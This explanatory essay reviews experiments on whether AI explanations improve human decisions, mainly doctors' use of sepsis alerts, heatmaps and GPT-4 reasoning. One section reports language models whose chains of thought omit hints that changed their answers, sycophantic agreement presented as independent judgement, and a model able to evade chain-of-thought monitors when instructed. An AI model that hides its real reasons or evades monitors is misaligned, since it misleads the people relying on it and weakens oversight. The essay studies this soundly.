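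However, highlighting words *at random* raised accuracy by 7 points, and the two figures are uncertain enough that the real effects may not differ. Since random highlights can't help anyone spot a fake, the gain must have another cause. According to *In Search of Verifiability*, the AI in this experiment was much more accurate than the people, so most likely any highlighting raised their accuracy by making them more willing to follow the AI. That works as long as the AI is better than the person, but it doesn't help the person catch the AI's mistakes.

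### When the doctor knows something the model doesn't

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient had a seizure shortly before the blood test. Muscle contractions during a seizure raise lactate without any infection, and the model has no input for seizures. An ideal reasoner would still not need an explanation, because she could work out the risk from all the facts, including the seizure. A real doctor has the model's estimate of 30% and wants to know how much of it depends on the lactate reading, which she no longer regards as a sign of sepsis.

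"Lactate +14" looks like the answer. Subtracting 14 points from 30% leaves 16%, below the 20% threshold, so she would hold off on antibiotics.

But the subtraction isn't valid, because SHAP divides the extra risk from having high lactate and fast breathing together between the two readings. When the doctor discounts the lactate, the whole effect of the combination should go, including the part that SHAP assigned to breathing rate. With only the breathing rate and the age, the model's expected output is 12%. Both 16% and 12% are below the threshold, so the mistake does no harm here. It would do harm if the patient had not had a seizure but was breathing fast because of a broken rib, and the doctor wanted to discount the breathing rate instead:

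| Reading the doctor discounts | Subtracting its attribution | Running the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 30 − 14 = 16% | 12% |
| Breathing rate | 30 − 8 = 22% | 18% |

In the second row, subtraction would lead her to give antibiotics and rerunning the model would not.

Subtraction would work if the model were additive, meaning that each input always added the same amount, but the sepsis model isn't. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that different attribution methods give the same result for additive models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends SHAP for showing which factors drove one patient's estimate but warns against using it to show how a variable relates to risk in general.

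The doctor should therefore rerun the model without the lactate, so that the software averages over the levels found in patients with the same breathing rate and age. She should not enter a normal lactate, because that would be evidence against sepsis. She has no such evidence, since the seizure hides what the reading would otherwise have been. If the software fills the gap with a normal value instead of averaging, the estimate will be too low.

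Even then, 12% is only a starting point. The seizure may also have made the patient breathe faster, in which case she should leave out both readings, and the estimate falls to 8%. But a serious infection can itself cause a seizure, and the rerun can't take account of the seizure, so sepsis may be more likely than the model's figure implies. A second blood test an hour or two later may be more useful than any of these calculations, since lactate from a seizure usually clears quickly.

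The attribution did help in one way, by showing the doctor that the alert depended heavily on lactate. She might not have known that the model used lactate. A list of the inputs with a button to leave one out would also have shown her that, and would have given her the right number.

### Two methods, two explanations

When the doctor reruns the model with a different input, she sees what it actually does. An attribution summarises many such runs, and can reasonably do so in more than one way. Lactate adds 10 points on its own and 18 after breathing rate, and SHAP averages these to 14. All three figures describe the model correctly, but they measure different things.

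Software packages offer many attribution methods, and these often give conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into conflicts. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one from COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. They trained a neural network (a model with many layers of simple calculations) to reproduce the COMPAS scores from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants.

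The methods agreed less on text. When a model sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. But LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case, agreed closely with SHAP about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to people who worked with these methods and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A doctor who sees only one of the explanations wouldn't even know that the other exists.

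*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains some of the conflict by pointing out that many of the methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed." On this view, a conflict indicates a fault only if both methods were meant to calculate the same quantity from the same starting point. This explanation helps the doctor only if the display shows which quantity she is looking at and she knows what to do with it.

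Explanation methods may also disagree most when the decision-maker most needs help. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a language model that sorted summaries of medical papers. Even the words picked out by SHAP and LIME, one of the two pairs of methods that agreed best, had an average overlap of only 0.31, where 1 means identical lists. Agreement was lower when the model was less confident.

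Even a single method can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions and found that the attributions differed. Two hospitals could therefore buy different sepsis alerts that gave every patient the same risk, but one might list lactate as the top factor and the other breathing rate. Each list could be faithful to its model, but a doctor would be misreading it if they took it as a ranking of what was wrong with the patient.

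### Does a chain of thought show what drove the answer?

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so they test its explanations by introducing a known influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. In a 2025 test, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 39% of these switches for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

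Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the worst model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of judging this, applied to the same cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

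One kind of hint relies on a model's tendency to agree with an answer someone has suggested. When these hints worked, the models acknowledged them in 53.9% of cases. A doctor might type, "I think this is pneumonia, what do you think?" If the model agrees because she suggested it, but gives reasons that refer only to the patient's symptoms, she will mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

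It also matters which text the doctor reads. These models write out their reasoning first and then a separate answer for the user. When Young searched for keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A busy doctor will probably read just the answer.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more faithful on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this by looking for contradictory answers to questions without hints. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a sensible-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

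In September 2026 OpenAI published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. The company's researchers use automatic monitors to check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and they call how well this works monitorability. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI, the evidence that Astra can evade the monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to do so. They found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. These results suggest that chains of thought won't automatically become more informative as models become more capable, but the tests don't measure whether a doctor would get an honest account of a diagnosis from a model that nobody has instructed to deceive her.

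### Checking a maze and checking a forecast

A doctor can't run tests with planted hints while a patient waits, but she could check whether the model's answer is right without knowing how the model got it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this check is what matters for a single decision. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence, whether the AI used it or found it afterwards.

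Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI claims that there is a way through and draws a path. Finding a path through a large maze takes a long time, but following one that is already drawn takes seconds. If the path never crosses a wall, the AI is right, but a path that does cross one doesn't prove the AI wrong, because there might be another way through. They suggest that even drawing 90% of the path would help, because the user would have little left to work out.

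A small change to the question can remove this advantage. Suppose the user must decide which of three exits is closest, and the AI draws a path to the one it recommends. The user can see that the path works but not whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to help little, whereas showing the shortest path to each exit would make comparison easy.

Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The program predicts that the defendant will be arrested again, and the explanation lists his age and previous arrests. The judge can check these facts, but they don't prove that the defendant will be arrested again. That depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so of two defendants with identical records, one may be arrested again and the other not. Fok and Weld argue that it makes no sense to call the judge right to follow the program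 in one of these cases and wrong in the other. They would ask whether the program was more likely than the judge to be right, given what was known at the time.

The sepsis alert is more like the forecast than the maze. The patient either has sepsis or doesn't, but laboratory tests for the infection can take days. The doctor can confirm that lactate is high and breathing is fast but still be unsure whether the patient has sepsis.

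An explanation might at least reveal that the model has made an absurd mistake, such as basing a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare. Models often make wrong predictions for plausible reasons, so nothing in the explanation looks odd. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who rejects its advice because of that reason will make a mistake. Even if she avoids this mistake, she still has to diagnose the patient herself.

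To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 decision tasks from published studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, where the explanation did not allow verification, the team failed to beat the better of the two. In the remaining three the team succeeded, but it also succeeded when people saw the AI's advice and confidence with no explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were published, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. The evidence would be stronger if they had classified the tasks first and predicted the results.

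Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation needn't let people verify the advice. It can also help by changing how likely they think the advice is to be right, even if they never become certain. In the seizure example, once the doctor learned that the alert depended on lactate, she still didn't know whether the patient had sepsis, but she had a good reason to doubt the 30%. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees, so part of the dispute is about what to call this. They would still expect little from feature attributions on most tasks, whereas Guo and colleagues would first measure how much useful information people are missing on the particular task.

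### Is it worth checking?

People may not check advice even when they can. Following it takes no effort, and checking it does. A simple way to state the choice is that checking is worthwhile when

$$qL > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is what the person gains by catching an error, and *c* is the cost of checking in time and effort. An explanation can help by reducing *c*. If the task is so easy that people can do it themselves in a moment, *c* is already small and there is little to reduce. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task, it doesn't reduce *c* at all.

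*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in a pilot study scored 83.5%, so participants had no strong reason to follow the AI blindly or to ignore it. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

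In the first experiment, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. On the small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. On the large mazes, people who saw the path followed wrong suggestions less often and chose the right exit more often than people who saw only the suggestion. We would expect this result if the path helps only when the maze is hard to solve without it.

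The second experiment kept the information the same but made it harder to use. The AI wrote the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right…") instead of highlighting it, so people had to trace each step on the maze to check it. They followed wrong suggestions more often with the list than with the highlighted path, and about as often as people who got no explanation. A third, smaller experiment made mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

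In the fourth experiment, people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, checking is worth an average of 0.2 cents per maze with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one, assuming that people who catch an error then find the right exit. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The highlighted path also reduced overreliance, confirming the result from the first experiment.

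In the last experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for doing it with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to estimate how many credits a person would give up for the explanation. People gave up more when the explanation saved them more effort, about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

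These results offer one reason why explanations have made no difference in other experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people can easily judge whether a review is positive without help, while the written arguments for answers to law school admission questions take too much effort to follow. However, they proposed this account after those experiments and haven't tested it on the same tasks.

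The stakes in a hospital are far higher than 50 cents, which should make doctors more willing to check. But doctors also have less time, and on a ward where most alerts are false, they may have stopped looking at the details. The maze experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

A more basic problem is that the explanations in these experiments were perfect. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who looked carefully would find the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP, by contrast, doesn't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. Of the 135 patients flagged by the sepsis alert, 95 don't have sepsis, and the attributions on their alerts may look just like those for the 40 who do.

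## Do explanations improve decisions in experiments?

An attribution that looks much the same on true and false alarms could still help, for instance by prompting a tired doctor to look again at the patient. Researchers test this by giving explanations to some people and not others, then comparing how often each group decides correctly. In the combined results of these experiments, people clearly decide better with a model's advice than without it, but adding an explanation improves their decisions very little, if at all.

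### Better than what?

To measure what explanations add, an experiment needs to compare people who see a model's predictions with explanations to people who see the predictions alone. Suppose people decide correctly 70% of the time with no help, 76% with predictions, and 77% with both predictions and explanations. Comparing the last group with the first shows a gain of 7 points, but the predictions account for 6 of those points and the explanations for only 1.

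Experiments use different tasks, and a gain of 1 point can be large on one and trivial on another. To combine them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary within the groups. The result is a standardised mean difference. A common version, Hedges' *g*, adds a correction for small experiments:

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}\left(1 - \frac{3}{4N-9}\right)$$

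Here *x̄*₁ is the average score with explanations, *x̄*₂ is the comparison group's average, *s* is the standard deviation and *N* is the total number of people. The correction lowers the result by about 4% with 20 people and hardly at all with 200. If the standard deviation in the example is 12 points, the difference is 7/12, or 0.58, compared with no help and 1/12, or 0.08, compared with the prediction alone. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

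### Combining the experiments

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to pool such experiments, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people did better with explained predictions than with no support, but found no effect of adding explanations to predictions. Their analysis covered only nine articles, too few to rule out a small effect.

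Haag tripled the number of articles to 27, covering 33 studies. All of them tested tasks where each decision was either right or wrong, and gave different support to different people. Haag left out experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, because what people learn under one can carry over to the next. These are the results:

| Explained predictions compared with | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
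|---|---|---|
| No support (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction alone (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Prediction alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Prediction alone, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Prediction alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be a gain of about 6 points and an effect of 0.09 a gain of about 1. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with the prediction alone about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

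Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common flaws were failing to say how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants afterwards. The 17 studies at low risk found a difference of 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Excluding the four high-risk studies lowers the overall figure to 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The comparison with no support doesn't have this problem, since the low-risk studies found a larger benefit (0.62) than those rated as having some concerns (0.37).

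In some experiments, however, the people who saw "prediction alone" also saw how confident the model was. If this helped them, the advantage of explanations over a bare prediction could be somewhat larger than 0.09.

### Why do the results vary?

Some of these experiments found that explanations helped, and others found that they made no difference or made decisions worse. Much of this disagreement is due to chance. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. Haag's 68 comparisons with prediction alone averaged about 113 people each, so their results would have differed even if explanations had the same small effect in all of them.

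Chance explains only about half of the variation between the results. Most of the rest comes from five unusual results. Without them, the share that chance doesn't explain drops from 50% to 15%, while the average effect stays about the same. Removing the most extreme results always makes the others look more consistent, so this drop doesn't prove that the five were flukes. Explanations may have really helped or harmed people in those settings.

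The experiments that Haag summarises include plausible examples of explanations helping people and of explanations misleading them. Chiaburu and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify species of wild bee, and pictures of similar bees made them more accurate, especially on difficult images. Bauer and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether to invest in borrowers. An attribution changed how much weight they gave to each of a borrower's characteristics, which sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions.

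Haag found no significant difference among three kinds of explanation (p = 0.49). Compared with prediction alone, the difference was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the figure for feature attributions is significantly above zero, but the other two estimates are so imprecise that either kind could be just as good.

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 179 people judged four loan applications, first with a model's prediction and then again with an explanation added. Counterfactual explanations raised the average number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of four, while the other two kinds made no significant difference. But nobody judged the applications again without an explanation, so part of the gain may have come from thinking again. The improvement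 was concentrated among people told that the model was 63% accurate. Those told that the same model was 96% accurate improved much less, perhaps because they saw little reason to question it.

Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. For example, telling people what would have changed the prediction may help them explore a problem but only slow them down when they have to sort comments quickly. This is reasonable, but Haag didn't measure fit, so these data don't test the theory. The effect may also depend on the person. In a geography-guessing task, *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that the effect of an explanation's format depended on people's experience and openness.

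### Beating the better of the two

People who get a model's advice can decide better than unaided people and still do worse than the model alone. If the model in the invented experiment is right 80% of the time, people who see its explanations are right 77% of the time, which is 7 points better than unaided people but 3 points worse than the model.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and compared each human-AI team with its more accurate member working alone. On average the teams did worse (*g* = −0.23). They tended to do better than either member alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether explanations changed how teams compared with their more accurate member, and found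 no significant effect. This test is less direct than Haag's comparison, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways, such as task difficulty.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continues this work with AI agents that search for new experiments, extract the results and update the average, with little human involvement. Its estimate for teams compared with their better member is −0.35. The confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap, so this isn't good evidence that teams have become worse.

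### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an influential experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for complementary performance. Earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than both the person alone and the team. As with the highlighted hotel reviews, people in those studies may have gained simply by following the AI more often.

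Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so that following it blindly would not improve their accuracy. People judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that most influenced the answer.

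People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Some invented numbers show how more agreement can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose people and the AI are each right in 80 of 100 cases when working alone:

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
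|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| With explanation | 75 | 9 | 84 |

With the explanation, people accept three more pieces of right advice and three more pieces of wrong advice. Now suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the explanation again raises agreement from 90% to about 94% when the advice is right and from 40% to 55% when it is wrong. Correct decisions would rise from about 88 to 91, because there is much more right advice than wrong advice to accept. The explanation would look helpful, even though people would accept a larger share of the AI's mistakes and still score below the 95 they would get by copying the AI.

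This is a reason to be cautious about the small average gain in Haag's meta-analysis. Some of that gain could come from people following an accurate model more often, and a hospital could get the same benefit by telling doctors how often the model is right.

### Letting people correct the model

A *concept bottleneck model* lets people change what the model has recognised and see whether its answer changes, whereas they can only agree or disagree with highlighted words. A neural network first decides which of a short list of concepts are present, such as "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. The model then computes its prediction as a weighted sum of those concepts. If the network has missed the stripes, the user can switch "striped chest" on and the prediction updates. This resembles rerunning the sepsis model without a misleading lactate reading. People can follow the weighted sum,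 but they cannot see how the network detects the concepts.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models on 705 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told apart two species of sparrow. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The accuracy of each group was:

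| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction alone | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People with concepts did not do significantly better than people with the prediction alone in either experiment. On the sparrows, both groups with concepts clearly did better than people who had no help, while the group with the prediction alone did not. Because the direct comparison was not significant, these results don't show that the concepts made the difference.

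Some details are more encouraging. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its prediction. People who could change the concepts mostly changed ones the model had detected incorrectly, as the designers intended, but about a third never changed any. On the sparrows, excluding these people raises the group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly higher than that of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.049).

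That last comparison is no longer fair. People who used the controls may have been more careful than those who didn't, and the prediction-only group still includes its careless members. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference with the emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since care might matter more when looking for faint markings on a bird than when reading an email.

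They conclude that such models help most when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use the controls. The experiments can't separate the effects of difficulty and clear concepts, because the sparrows were unfamiliar and had clearly visible features, while the emails were familiar and had vaguer ones. An experiment with unfamiliar objects and vague concepts would help show which matters more.

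### Can people use what they understand?

People can come to understand an algorithm without an explanation, by watching what it does. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants weren't told how the ranking worked. After practicing with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

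Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's rankings correctly only if the algorithm met three conditions. It had to use an idea that readily comes to mind, such as the number of likes, rather than something like the share of odd digits in a post's statistics. It had to use a single idea, not a mixture of unrelated factors. And it had to apply that idea much as the person would. People predicted the ranking correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, when guessing would have given 50%.

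The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. People did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, even though nobody could follow its calculation, and badly when the algorithm only counted how many of the punctuation marks were commas.

The experiment didn't test whether this kind of understanding leads to better decisions, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Some people predicted well with a false theory. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked because length happened to be correlated with those figures in this set of posts, and it could fail badly on another set.

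Requiring the algorithm to judge as the person would is a bigger problem for decision support. Suppose a nurse can predict nearly every sepsis alert because the alert goes off for patients who already look ill to her. She understands the alert well but learns little from it. The most useful alerts would be for patients who look fine but are in danger, and she wouldn't have predicted those. On the other hand, knowing what normally sets off the alert could help her notice when it works abnormally, such as when it doesn't go off for a patient who is obviously deteriorating.

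People who can predict a model's behaviour may still miss its mistakes, as in the apartment-price experiments. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that good teamwork depends on knowing when the AI errs, which they call its "error boundary". Popowski and colleagues agree that detecting errors is a different task from predicting behaviour, and say it often requires knowing how the algorithm works internally.

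### Ten sparrows and ten weeks

Most of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task and little at stake. In the sparrow experiment, only the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus. A clinician knows far more than an online volunteer and might get more from an explanation, or might need it less. The tasks also had two possible answers, and the researchers knew which was correct, whereas a doctor may have several treatments to choose from and never learn which would have been best. Haag counted only accuracy, not time saved or anything people learned for later cases.

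Perhaps the biggest difference from real work is that each participant used the system only once. The people who classified sparrows saw ten birds and never learned whether they had been right. A doctor may see the same kind of alert thousands of times. Over that time, the doctor could learn from the explanations which alerts to doubt, or could stop reading the explanations after a week.

Researchers often ignore this even in randomised trials. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes through repeated use. They show what the others could miss by distinguishing four effects. Suppose that in the tenth week of a trial, doctors diagnose these shares of patients correctly:

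| Weeks one to nine | Week ten | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | 70% |
| No alert | Alert | 78% |
| Alert | Alert | 72% |
| Alert | No alert | 66% |

The *immediate effect* of giving doctors the alert for the first time is 78 − 70, or +8 points. The *habituation effect* of having used it before is 72 − 78, or −6 points. The *global effect* of using the alert throughout is the sum of the two, +2 points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between experienced users whose alert is taken away and doctors who never had it. It is 66 − 70, or −4 points, which suggests that the experienced users have lost some of their own skill.

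A trial that gave the alert to half the doctors for ten weeks would show only the +2. The hospital might decide that the alert was nearly useless, when it had worked well until doctors got tired of it. Fixing that problem calls for fewer false alarms, which may not require a different model.

A trial can be more misleading if it chooses at random for each *patient* whether the doctor sees the alert. The same doctors then treat patients with and without the alert, so the habits they form with it also affect what they do without it. If those habits had changed as much as in the table, the results would be 72% with the alert and 66% without it. That gain of 6 points is three times the true global effect.

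Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some doctors always have the alert, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs more doctors than a simple trial to measure the global effect equally precisely. Researchers could test explanations the same way, by showing every doctor the alert and varying only the timing of the explanations. They could then see whether doctors who had used explanations for nine weeks were better at spotting false alarms in the tenth, and whether any improvement lasted after the explanations stopped.

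## Do explanations help trained professionals?

In experiments with doctors, nurses and radiographers (the staff who take X-rays), explanations have usually added little to the effect of the advice itself, and professionals often follow advice that is wrong. One recent experiment with written reasoning found a larger benefit, although the reasoning may not have caused all of it. A radiologist, unlike most online volunteers, knows which parts of a chest X-ray bear on a diagnosis, so she might notice when an explanation makes no medical sense and reject the advice. She might also catch the mistake without an explanation. The experiments give only weak support to either idea.

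### A heatmap on the wrong part of the X-ray

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a fault in a model when the explanation made it visible. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of real patients whose lungs were failing. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Without help, their diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. An AI model then gave a rating for each disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

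Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted features that reveal a patient's age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

The University of Michigan, the researchers' own institution, reports in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not offset this loss.

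The 1.5-point gain from adding heatmaps to the accurate model's advice is close to the average gain in Haag's meta-analysis. The result for the biased models is more surprising. Fok and Weld doubted that explanations would often reveal an absurd mistake, but the researchers made sure that the heatmaps in this experiment did, and many clinicians still accepted the diagnosis.

To benefit from a heatmap like this, a clinician has to notice that the bright patch lies outside the lungs, realise that the model is therefore using something irrelevant, and discount its rating. Then she has to make the diagnosis herself, which clinicians got wrong about a quarter of the time even without misleading advice. Jabbour thinks the difficulty starts with understanding what a heatmap shows. Some clinicians may also have dismissed the misplaced colours as harmless imprecision.

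AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient safety website, adds that the clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 states and that each series of cases included three with biased advice. The clinicians had little chance to learn the pattern from only three cases. Someone who used the same biased model for months might start to wonder why it kept highlighting the bones of elderly patients.

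### Reasoning in words

Unlike a heatmap, which only marks a region, a language model can describe what is there in a sentence, such as "the lesion has a thin wall and contains smaller cysts", that a radiologist can compare with the image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

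The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third was a chain of thought that led step by step to a single diagnosis.

| Support | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no support |
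|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | |
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from the chain of thought was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw it also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the diagnosis alone. This difference measures what the reasoning added, and it is several times the average effect in experiments with lay people.

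But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The experiment's 2,020 assessments came from only 101 people, and this comparison is between groups of 23 and 24. A few unusually good radiologists in one group could account for much of the difference. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the difference was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081).

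GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, for 80% of patients instead of 75%. That better advice could have raised radiologists' accuracy even if none of them read the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in these two groups gave the same diagnosis about 90% of the time. When it was wrong, they repeated it about 30% of the time, so at most 70% of their answers were right. Correcting the advice on one patient would therefore raise accuracy on that patient by 20 to 90 points. GPT-4 was right on one more patient in every 20 when it reasoned step by step, so the overall gain would be roughly 1 to 4.5 points, or from a seventh to more than half of the 7.2 points.

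Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When their statistical model accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times higher with the chain of thought than with the diagnosis alone (P = 0.016). But when they kept only the patients for whom all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They correctly point out that the second analysis leaves out the patients for whom AI support made the most difference, but on those patients some radiologists had better advice than others, which is the advantage the analysis was meant to remove.

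A cleaner experiment would show all the radiologists the same diagnoses but give only some of them the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues kept the outputs as GPT-4 produced them because a hospital that asks for step-by-step reasoning will get both the reasoning and any improvement in the diagnosis. The 12.2-point gain is a reasonable estimate of what that hospital might see under similar conditions, but it is less useful for finding out whether the explanation helped.

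### Did the radiologists check the reasoning?

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the chain of thought helped radiologists find GPT-4's mistakes. The record of when they followed its advice suggests something else:

| Support | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
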